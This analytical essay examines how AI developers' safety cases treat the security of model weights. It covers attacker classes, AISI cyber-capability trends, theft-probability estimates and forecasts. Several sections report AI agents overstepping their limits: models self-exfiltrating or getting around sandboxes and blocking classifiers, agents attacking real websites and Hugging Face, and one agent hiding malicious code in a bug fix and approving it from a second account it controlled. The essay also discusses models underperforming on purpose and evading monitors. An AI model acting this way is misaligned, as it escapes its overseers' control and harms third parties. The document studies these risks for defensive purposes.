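With half the work automated, the criminal group can do twice as much, which is still far short of OC4. To match OC4, it would need to automate 95% of the work (a = 0.95). The last 5% may be hard to automate, since it could include entering a building or recruiting an employee, and a state also has infrastructure and legal cover that AI can't supply. A group is therefore likely to move up a class first on the purely digital routes to the weights.

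The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how much cyberattack work AI can do alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, uses a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained target systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do but keeps results comparable over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

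In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or growth by a factor of 5.9 a year instead of 2.8. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the tests include only six tasks of that length.

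AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the attacker starts with a foothold. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Mythos Preview checkpoint also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". The ranges are small and nobody defends them, so the results don't show that a model could break into an AI company. They suggest that an intruder who already has a foothold needs fewer skilled people to carry out the rest of the attack.

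Attackers already use AI in real operations. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) found that adversaries using AI could work faster, across a wider attack surface and with fewer resources. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic can only observe its own service, so these cases don't show what attackers do with open-weight models. According to ai.rud.is, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but the site provides no test results.

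Theft could speed this up. Someone who stole a model with strong hacking skills could train away its refusals and use it to try to steal the same developer's next model.

### The model as a possible insider

An agent that writes code and runs jobs on a developer's network has some of the access of an employee. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker argued that developers should treat AIs in data centres as a new type of insider threat, partly because they may act with more autonomy than insider security has had to handle. The danger most relevant to custody of the weights is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's network.

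Anthropic's risk reports use weight security as a barrier against self-exfiltration, which the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes among eight pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the model had limited ability to reason in ways its overseers couldn't follow and to carry out complex long-term plans, and that these limits would make ambitious harm very difficult "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards". The argument therefore depends on how the safeguards compare with the model's abilities, and a more capable model might get past the same safeguards.

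In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) extended the analysis to Mythos Preview, which staff were using heavily as an autonomous agent. It assessed separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether an attempt would succeed, and it considered weight security as part of the second question. Anthropic acknowledged that its blocking measures made some of these pathways harder but did not directly target them. It also thought the model could probably bypass at least one of its two main restrictions on internal agents, sandboxing and blocking classifiers, because the model had already got around earlier versions for harmless purposes.

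ASL-3 security is not meant to protect against insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent can have that access, so a safety case could not cite ASL-3 as sufficient protection against such an agent. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview occasionally received relatively sensitive internal access.

Monitoring after the event can't replace the barrier. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give its monitors several chances to notice. If a model attacks at each of n opportunities independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

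n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

Even if the model chose p to maximize this probability, the probability would be only 44% with three opportunities and about 37% with many. This argument is useful for damage that the developer can undo, but it offers little reassurance about exfiltration, where one successful attempt is enough.

Later models have weakened the February argument about limited abilities. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported its strongest cyber results so far and ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at completing side tasks without being detected. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" in April to "low" in August. According to ai.rud.is, the increase was mostly a precaution,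 since Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

In August, Anthropic argued that it would catch self-exfiltration and limit the harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted both claims and saw no reason to presume that an escaped model would do little damage. He pointed out that Anthropic had failed to notice its models hacking real websites during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past runs. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said that review covered 141,006 runs and asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach. A safety case that relies on custody needs an answer to that question.

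### Containment failures in 2026

The hacking that thezvi mentions consisted of three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and that they reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate AISI test in late July, testers deliberately gave models internet access. ai.rud.is reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

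In the most serious of these cases, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix to an open-source project. It then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. Two-person approval for access to the weights is also vulnerable to a single agent controlling both accounts.

In one of the events that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. thezvi blames the hack on a series of failures at OpenAI. He considers most of the resulting harm incidental, including some corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline.

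thezvi does not describe the hack as a theft of OpenAI's weights, and it doesn't show that the agents could have reached them. It is evidence about containment more generally, because a leading developer failed to stop its own agents from attacking another company. A safety case that relies on isolation to keep a model away from its own weights should therefore include tests of the isolation, using a model at least as capable as the one inside.

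Since the incidents, Anthropic has added monitoring, hardened its training and test environments, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These steps address known causes, but it is too early to tell how well they work against stronger models.

### More reason to steal and more places to steal from

Anthropic's August risk report has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is summarises. It names three trends that make protection harder:

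- New computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Models improve faster than defences mature, so motivated attackers become more sophisticated than the developer can reliably stop.
- Other ways of getting unrestricted use of a model become more expensive, which makes theft relatively more attractive.

The last of these is partly a side effect of good safeguards. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation both make it harder to get what a thief wants by other means. Suppose a rival company values a full copy of the model at $100 million. A theft attempt costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success, for an expected gain of $10 million. Distillation would cost $30 million and produce a weaker model worth $50 million, for a gain of $20 million, so a rival that cares only about money chooses distillation.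 If new defences double the cost of distillation to $60 million, it becomes a loss, and theft is the better choice even though security around the weights hasn't changed. (All these figures are invented.)

A more capable model is also worth more to a thief. In the same example, a model worth $200 million would raise the expected gain from $10 million to $30 million. Customers may also have no access to a developer's best model, which gives a rival that wants its full abilities a stronger reason to steal it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, and thezvi adds that it is for internal use only.

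The growth in sites matters most when a developer expands quickly. A copy of the weights in a new building with half-finished access controls is an easier target for a thief, even if the original data centre is as secure as before. A security assessment done before the expansion does not cover the new building.

### Defenders use AI too

The tools that help attackers find flaws can help developers fix them first. AISI notes that defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan customers' code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's vetted partners can also use Mythos 5 to secure critical software.

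A developer has advantages over an attacker because it has its own source code, can use its strongest model before outsiders can, and can repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. But it has to find and fix every serious flaw on the routes to the weights, while an attacker may need only one. Better code also doesn't protect against a bribed employee. For now, the appendix's second trend suggests that Anthropic expects attackers to gain faster than defenders.

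Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes meant to contain it. Anthropic expects this to make escape less likely unless the model consistently underperforms on purpose when searching, so the defence against the model as an insider depends partly on the model's honesty.

### When the claim should expire

A claim of weight security should therefore have an expiry date, and the developer can base it on measured cyber capability. Suppose testers attack the defences with AI help whose time horizon is m times that of the models attackers can currently use, and they fail to reach the weights. If the horizon doubles every D months, attackers will have comparable help after

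T = D × log₂ m

months. The table applies this to AISI's estimates from before Mythos Preview.

| Margin in the test (m) | D = 8 months | D = 4.7 months | D = 4.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4.7 months | 4.1 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 9.4 months | 8.2 months |
| 8 | 24 months | 14.1 months | 12.3 months |

A time horizon measures success on test tasks, not the chance of stealing weights, so these dates are at best upper limits. The true date could be earlier if a model jumps ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

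Regular reviews help but can come too late. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 between reports. The August report also covered events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi. A safety case should therefore include triggers for an early review.

For outside attackers, the trigger should depend on the best model they can use without restrictions, which may be an open-weight model. For AI insiders, it should depend on the developer's most capable internal model, even if nobody plans to release it. The developer needs to test new checkpoints as well as new products, because AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved without a new release. It will also have to replace the tests as models master them. AISI is building cyber ranges with active defences, which would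 give better evidence about guarded networks than its current ranges do.

The safety case should specify in advance what the developer will do when a trigger is met. The developer could repeat the attack tests with stronger AI help, cut its internal agents' access, or move the weights behind better defences. It should not rely on the old result until it has done enough to support the claim again.

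## Estimating the chance of theft and adding it to the risk

Even a well-tested claim that the weights are secure leaves some chance of theft. A safety case that gives a figure for risk should include that chance, which the figure for a hosted service leaves out. Including it adds one term to the calculation, but the inputs to that term are hard to estimate.

Let r₀ be the chance, over some period, of the harm that the safety case has to exclude, if the developer keeps custody of the weights. Let r₁ be the chance of the same harm if someone has stolen them, and let q be the chance of theft in the period. The total risk is

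R = (1 − q) r₀ + q r₁

Suppose that in the biology example r₀ is 0.1% a year, r₁ is 2% and q is 5%. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.) Then R is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.195%. A 5% chance of theft nearly doubles the risk, and the theft term makes up slightly more than half of it.

The formula also gives the largest chance of theft that a risk limit L allows:

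q_max = (L − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

With a limit of 0.15%, q can be at most 0.05 / 1.9, or about 2.6%. This maximum is often more useful than R itself, because a developer may be able to argue that q is below 2.6% without knowing whether it is 0.5% or 2%. Better safeguards on the hosted service raise the maximum. If the developer halves r₀ to 0.05%, q can be as high as 5.1%. If r₀ already equals L, q must be zero to stay within the limit.

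### Several thieves

A single q hides differences between thieves. With qⱼ as the chance of theft by a thief of type j, and rⱼ as the risk after that theft, the formula becomes

R = r₀ + Σⱼ qⱼ (rⱼ − r₀)

This treats the thefts as alternatives, which is accurate enough when each one is unlikely. The table splits the same 5% among three thieves.

| Thief | Chance of theft | Risk after theft | Added risk |
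|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who publishes the weights | 0.5% | 6% | 0.030% |
| Criminal group that sells access | 1% | 4% | 0.039% |
| State that keeps its copy private | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.007% |

R is now about 0.176%. The state accounts for 70% of the chance of theft but less than 10% of the added risk, because it has little use for help with a known pathogen. The thieves most able to steal the weights may often be the least likely to cause the harm in question. A developer who combined the state's chance of theft with the criminals' r₁ would greatly overstate the risk.

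But the state's low figure depends on its copy staying private. If there is a 10% chance that the copy leaks to the public, the risk after a state theft rises to 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 6%, or 0.87%. The state's row then adds 0.027%, and R returns to about 0.195%. For a harm that the state might want to cause, such as an attack on another country's power grid, the state's row could easily be the largest.

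### Several years

Theft can't be undone, so the risk accumulates. If h is the chance of theft in any one year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights by the end of year t is

qₜ = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

The table below shows the example with h = 5%. For simplicity, it treats each theft as happening at the start of the year.

| Year | Chance that someone has the weights | Risk in that year |
|---|---|---|
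| 1 | 5.0% | 0.195% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.285% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.371% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.452% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.530% |

Over five years the risks add up to about 1.8%, compared with 0.5% if the weights stay secure. To keep the fifth year's risk under the 0.15% limit, the developer would need to reduce h from 2.6% to about 0.5% a year.

The number of years should be how long the weights remain dangerous, which may be longer than the developer sells the model. If the developer deletes all its copies of a retired model, h falls to zero from then on, but any copy stolen earlier remains. h may also rise from year to year as attackers improve.

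### The record of leaks and thefts

The obvious way to estimate q, the chance of theft, is from past incidents. The two leaks that RAND describes, of models from Meta and Mistral, both came through outsiders who had legitimate access. They are good evidence for a developer who gives model files to customers or evaluators, but weaker evidence about theft from a developer's own servers.

The closest case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. In the first, a criminal group stole billing information and login secrets. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider that Fireworks used for research machines, and from there reached datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks said the compromised data included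 model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first intrusion exposed "partially created" models in some cases.

These accounts don't establish whose models the attackers reached. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so the files may have included copies of public models, customers' private versions, or both. No frontier developer's closed model is known to have been stolen in this case, but it shows that attackers can reach model files through a supplier's supplier, a route that a developer's own security tests might not cover.

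Theft of other secrets from AI companies is better documented. *Security* mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Google has a strong reputation for security, so the case suggests an insider can take valuable files from a well-defended company. But 500 documents are far smaller than a frontier model, so they would get past limits on outbound data that would stop a terabyte.

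Several other incidents in 2026 were near misses:

- METR lost an API key in March. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that the thieves used about $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems in an attempt to reach frontier models.
- During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).
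- Security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software, as thezvi reported in *AI #192*.

Near misses help in estimating h, the yearly chance of theft, because they are more common than thefts. If a developer expects four serious intrusions a year and thinks each has a 2% chance of reaching the weights, h is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. The 2% is still a judgement, but it is narrower than a guess at h, and the developer can test it by hiring a team to try to reach the weights from inside the network.

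#### What a clean record proves

Suppose five leading developers have each kept closed models for three years without a known theft. That makes 15 developer-years and no events. If the yearly chance of theft is h, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − h)¹⁵. The highest h that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − h)¹⁵ = 0.05

which gives about 18%. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, in which the upper limit after n trials without an event is roughly 3/n. Here it gives 20%. The clean record is therefore compatible with a one-in-five chance of theft each year at each developer. Bringing the limit down to the 2.6% of the earlier example would take about 115 developer-years, or 23 years for the same five companies.

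The best guess is a separate figure from the upper limit, and it depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who began by treating every value of h as equally likely would estimate h at 1/17, or 5.9%. Another standard starting point gives about 3%, and there is too little data to choose between the two.

The calculation also assumes that the developers are alike and that nothing changes from year to year, which is doubtful when both attackers and models are improving quickly. A bigger problem is that it counts only publicly known thefts. If the public learns of a fraction d of thefts, the upper limit becomes 3/(nd), so it rises from 20% to 40% when d is one half.

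There are good reasons to think d is low for the most capable attackers. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. (How much a year without alarms should lower a developer's own estimate depends on its monitoring, which a later section covers.)

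### From feasibility ratings to a probability

A developer would need to make several further judgements to convert RAND's feasibility ratings into q, even though the ratings cover each class of attacker separately and so seem a more direct source.

For these ratings, an attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The target is assumed to have only basic security, except where the method is meant to defeat a particular defence. Each rating is for the most capable attacker in the class and takes into account whether that attacker would accept the cost and risk. It covers a single operation, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations are likely.

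Requiring several steps lowers the chance of theft, while repeated attempts raise it. If a theft needs three steps and an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at each, one operation succeeds 2.7% of the time. With 20 such operations in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.973²⁰, or 42%. The transfer-time formula given earlier could help estimate the chance of completing the last step, getting the file out. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which probably understates the chance for a skilled attacker, since an attacker who is good at the first step is likely to be good at the others.

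The 30% doesn't come from RAND either, because a rating of 2 or 3 has no fixed percentage. The ratings are more useful for deciding which routes to include in the estimate. For a criminal group, a developer could reasonably leave out the eight methods that RAND rates as feasible only for states. RAND's experts also agreed much more about amateurs, criminals and insiders than about states, so the ratings are least useful for states, where q may be largest.

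### Forecasts of theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how secure AI companies will be in each period of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Dean adapts RAND's security levels by attaching a probability to them. For example, a developer is at level 3 for weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating an OC3 attempt to steal its frontier weights in under two months.

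Dean judged that leading US start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, and that Google might be at level 3. He based this on the number of staff who work with the weights and on the companies' incentives. In the forecast, the leading US company reaches level 3 by December 2026, China steals the company's most advanced model in early 2027, and the company moves to level 4 in response.

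That theft is an event in a single scenario, so it doesn't give a probability. Dean's definition uses a 95% chance of stopping one attempt, which is much weaker protection than it sounds. A developer that faces ten independent attempts at that level has a 40% chance of losing the weights.

Dean also estimates that, as a starting figure, about 0.5% of employees with access to a leading company's secrets are spies or under coercion, which Dean describes as roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people almost certainly includes at least one such employee, while a group of 50 has a 22% chance of including one. Neither probability is q, because a compromised employee still has to get the file out, but the difference between them indicates how much a developer could gain by cutting access.

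Dean estimates that a model trying to steal its own weights would have a below 1% chance of succeeding in December 2026, 4% in August 2027 and 30% in December 2027. Dean started from a poll of ten people about how good at hacking a model would have to be, then lowered the estimates to allow for large files and strong security. To get the chance of such a theft, a developer would have to multiply these estimates by the chance that the model tries.

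#### A poll that is easy to misread

Dean's best-known figure comes from a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not the chance of theft. Someone who thought the chance was 55% and someone who thought it was 95% could both have agreed. A chance of just over 50% in five years is about 13% a year for the whole US industry, or between 3% and 4% a year for each of four developers if the risk is spread evenly. So the poll supports a q well above zero for states, but not a particular value. People who attend a workshop on AI security may also be more worried about theft than their colleagues.

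#### Prediction sites

Public forecasting sites give actual probabilities, but few people have answered their questions about stolen weights, and the wording matters a great deal.

The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 1 January 2030. It had six forecasters on 28 December 2024, too few for their median to be strong evidence. The question is also broad, since its wording seems to include a leak of a small, obsolete model.

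A narrower question, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, concerns the Hugging Face incident and whether OpenAI's agents "exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights". On 9 September 2026, the forecast stood at 7%, with 14 forecasters. It resolves yes only if the theft happened and someone confirms it in time. If a real theft had an even chance of being confirmed by then, 7% would imply a 14% chance that the agents took weights.

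Manifold lets people bet play money on future events. On 9 May 2026, the price in its market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* implied a 41% chance that Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose, before 2027, a cyberattack in which it believed the attacker stole the weights of a proprietary model. A leak by an employee might not count.

A 41% chance of at least one theft across the four companies in the remaining eight months is equivalent to about 18% a year for each company. But the 41% covers only announced thefts. If only half of thefts were announced in time, the chance of at least one theft would be 82%, which seems too high to accept on this evidence. The market was also thinly traded. One automated trader, whose own estimate for the market's question was 18%, reported that its bet of 78 units had moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The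 price is therefore weak evidence for any particular q.

Another market, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…*, has more careful rules. A stolen checkpoint counts if the finished model would have used more than 10²⁶ operations and the checkpoint is at least 70% trained or already has frontier capabilities. An explicit denial by the victim weighs heavily against a yes. These rules make the question easier to settle, but a theft that nobody traced to Russia would not count.

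A safety case needs an estimate of the chance that someone steals the weights, whether or not anyone finds out. Dean's ten respondents gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a theft by a state in 2027 within a month. The public could well take longer to learn of it, so a forecast of publicly announced thefts is best treated as a lower estimate of actual thefts.

### Structured estimates from experts

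A developer could instead ask experts about its own weights. The usual method is a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, discuss their differences, and then estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a model that breaks a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every part.

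The method wasn't designed for weight theft, but it carries over easily. With N attackers who each make m attempts a year, and a chance s that any one attempt succeeds,

h = 1 − (1 − s)^(Nm)

An expert might give these values:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers (N) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attempts each per year (m) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of success per attempt (s) | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
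| Yearly chance of theft (h) | 0.4% | 7.7% | 70% |

The range in the last row is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at the same time. A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a value for each input from the expert's range, calculating h, and repeating this thousands of times. The results show how often h falls below any given limit.

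*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack that AI might assist. For one of them, nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Their estimates of how much AI would help varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The estimates also varied more for more advanced AI capabilities, and the experts differed greatly in how sure they were of their own ranges.

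If the same is true of weight theft, the number of serious attempts will be harder to estimate than the chance that one succeeds. A developer's logs would help count attempts by clumsy attackers, but not by those who leave no trace. Intelligence agencies may know more about state attackers, which is a good reason to include people who have worked in intelligence on the panel.

The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and their estimates of total risk were lower too. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. These errors would lead a safety case to understate both the risk and the uncertainty, so simulated experts look like a poor substitute for human ones here.

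How a developer combines the experts' answers can decide whether the estimate meets the limit. Suppose nine experts put q at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median is 2%, which is within the 2.6% limit, but the mean is about 9%, well above it. R rises in proportion to q, so if the developer gives every expert equal weight, the mean is the correct figure for expected risk. However, one or two pessimists can dominate a mean, so the developer should publish all nine answers and explain any decision to discount one.

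### Why r₁ may be the weakest input

The risk if the weights are stolen, r₁, can vary even more than the chance of theft, which gets most of the attention. It depends on who takes the weights, whether the copy spreads, how well the thief can retrain the model, and how much the model adds to what people can already do. With r₀ at 0.1% and the limit at 0.15%, changes in r₁ greatly affect how high a chance of theft is tolerable.

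| Risk after theft (r₁) | Largest tolerable q |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.25% |

Two developers could agree completely about their security and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about r₁.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have much financial value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. By the same reasoning, r₁ would stay close to r₀ for most of a model's life. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, so r₁ may be highest before launch, when a risk estimate for the public service doesn't yet apply.

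Greig summarises findings by Google's security researchers that criminal groups hijack companies' access to language models and resell it, in some cases running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A gang that stole weights would therefore find an existing market for access, which raises r₁. But hijacking an account is much easier than stealing a frontier model, so criminals may have less reason to attempt theft while hijacking remains possible, which would lower q.

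The two inputs can also rise together. For example, two futures might be equally likely. In one, AI progress is slow, q is 2% and r₁ is 0.5%. In the other, progress is fast, q is 10% and r₁ is 3.5%. Multiplying the average q (6%) by the average r₁ (2%) gives 0.12% for the theft term, but multiplying q by r₁ within each future and then averaging gives 0.18%. A developer who asks one panel about theft and another about harm, then multiplies their averages, could miss a third of the risk in this way.

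### Whether the numbers give false precision

A sceptic could fairly object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. Readers may remember a figure such as 0.195% long after they have forgotten the assumptions behind it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

But a developer who leaves out the estimate and reports r₀ as the total risk in a safety case is in effect assuming that q is zero or that r₁ equals r₀. A q of zero is harder to defend than most of the estimates above. A developer who thinks theft would add no risk can say so and give reasons.

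Verbal estimates also have problems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that a word such as "significantly" is harder to prove wrong than a number, so people learn less from it when events turn out differently. Two reviewers might also agree that theft is "unlikely" when one means a 1% chance and the other means 20%. In the example, the risk is within the limit at 1% and far above it at 20%.

The objection does apply to how a developer presents the result. A range is more honest than a single figure, and is often enough to show whether q exceeds the limit. If every plausible value of q lies between 5% and 20%, the developer has exceeded a 2.6% limit and doesn't need a better estimate. If the range is 0.5% to 10%, the estimate can't settle the question, and the developer should say so in the safety case. Some researchers prefer coarse bands that each span a factor of ten. These avoid false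 precision, but a band from 1% to 10% would also leave it unclear whether q exceeds 2.6%.

A developer might also work out the largest tolerable chance of theft, q, and then find experts who estimate that chance to be just below the limit. To guard against this, the experts should give their estimates before they learn the limit, and at least some of them should have no stake in the launch.

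## Whether a safety case should assume weight security or argue for it

Suppose the developer in the biology example has estimated the chance of theft and thinks it is low enough. In the safety case, it could simply state that the weights are secure, or it could also give its reasons so that reviewers can examine them.

### Three ways to place the premise

The simplest option is to assume weight security without arguing for it, as in "we assume that the weights stay in our custody". A reviewer can call this implausible but has no evidence to examine. If someone steals the weights, the argument no longer supports the top claim, and nobody is responsible for noticing the theft or responding to it.

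With a managed assumption, the developer still takes the premise as true, but names an owner responsible for it, sets up a monitor to check that it remains true, and links to a separate security case in which security staff argue for it. A reviewer can ask whether the security case covers the right attackers and files, whether the monitor would detect a failure, and whether the owner has the authority to restrict the service. If the premise fails, the owner must suspend and review the safety case. Safety reviewers can approve the safety case without judging the security argument, so they rely on someone else having judged it.

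The developer can also argue for weight security as a sub-claim with its own evidence. Reviewers then can't accept the top claim until they accept the sub-claim, and they can challenge any step in the argument for it. For example, they can ask whether the testers who tried to steal the weights also attacked the cloud provider's machines. Bad test results weaken the case for the top claim even if nobody has stolen the weights. If someone does steal them, the sub-claim is false, and the case for the top claim fails unless the developer can show that the risk would be acceptable anyway.

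A theft of the weights can make the top claim false, depending on how the claim is worded. "Our service keeps the risk below the limit" can stay true after a theft because it covers only the service, while "The risk from our model is below the limit" may become false. A developer can therefore avoid the question of weight security by wording the top claim narrowly. That is honest as long as whoever approves the release understands how little the claim covers.

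Whether a safety case assumes weight security or argues for it also affects how confident a reader can be in the top claim. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure that the top claim is true if the weights are secure, and 90% sure that the weights are secure (both figures are invented). They can then be at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, sure of the top claim. If the safety case only assumes that the weights are secure, it supports only the 95% figure, and readers have to guess how likely the assumption is to be true.

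### How published work handles it

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* openly assumes weight security without arguing for it. Its summary table lists weights "secured against tampering or theft" among the main assumptions of control arguments, and a later passage extends this to alignment arguments. The paper explains that the assumption may become harder to satisfy because institutions with strong hacking skills will want models more as they improve, so security has to keep up. It refers readers to RAND for how to achieve this. According to the introduction, a comprehensive safety case would probably also need to verify weight security, but the paper covers only arguments from model evaluations.

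The paper's worked example shows how easily such an assumption can be overlooked. An AI agent prepares training data inside a company for a year, and the developer wants to show that it is unlikely to poison the data. After three rounds of tests and improvements, an agent that tried would succeed about 0.75% of the time. The outline of the safety case lists what this figure depends on, including that the testers' attacks are as capable as a misaligned agent's, and that monitoring, human review and the shutdown process stay effective. The outline does not mention theft. A reader who remembered the assumption could include it under "stay effective", but a reviewer who had only the outline might never think of it.

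The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues doesn't include even an assumption about theft.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is more explicit. It argues that the company's safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons meet its own standard, and it describes seven ways someone might still get sustained help with such a weapon. Two involve theft. In one, the person steals the weights and uses the model privately. In the other, a thief widely releases a version without safeguards, and the person uses that.

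Anthropic considered both unlikely. It supports the first judgement in one sentence, stating that theft would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers" because of controls under its separate security standard. For the second, it adds that the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down.

The same report covers jailbreaks in far more detail. Of 339 testers who got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four answered all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic also listed reasons to doubt this evidence, such as its use of smaller classifiers in production. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which readers can check later. The report gives no comparable test results, doubts or prediction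 for its claim about theft. In Anthropic's defence, it interpreted its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, not strong assurance on every route.

The 2025 report also has some features of a managed assumption. If Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But the list of things to monitor, which includes jailbreaks, access controls and leaked credentials, has no separate item for weight theft. Thirty days may also be too long to respond to a theft, because people can copy a stolen file many times in one day.

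The February 2026 risk report comes closest to treating weight security as a sub-claim. In it, Anthropic recommends that developers of models with this kind of capability make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through use of the product or theft of the weights. Anthropic says it has made this argument for its own models. The report covers the same two theft routes, and an appendix describes ten security controls and six categories of attack.

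The wording had become slightly weaker, describing theft as very challenging for "the majority of attackers" instead of the vast majority. This may be only an edit. Weight security isn't on the report's list of safeguard changes, although Anthropic redacted one item. Either way, the share of attackers who would fail is the wrong measure, because one successful theft may be enough to cause the harm.

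Anthropic's August report also has an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is, findings about offensive hacking did more than anything else to change the report, including this appendix, even though offensive hacking isn't one of the report's four threat models and has no chapter or formal rating. These findings therefore changed the support for the security premise, and someone who reads only the chapter on biological weapons could easily miss that.

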